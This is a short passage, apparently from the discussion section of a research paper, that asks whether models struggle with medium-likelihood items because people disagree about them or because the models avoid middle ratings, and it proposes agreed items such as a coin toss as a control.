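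It is unclear whether disagreement itself causes the difficulty. In these data, people never agreed closely that something had a medium likelihood, so the items they disagreed on are also the items in the middle of the scale. A model that simply avoids middle ratings would produce the same result. To separate the two explanations, a study would need items that people agree have a medium likelihood, such as a tossed coin landing heads. If the models answer 50 there, as people presumably would, then they don't avoid middle ratings in general, and the disagreement or the vagueness of the everyday situations is a more likely cause.
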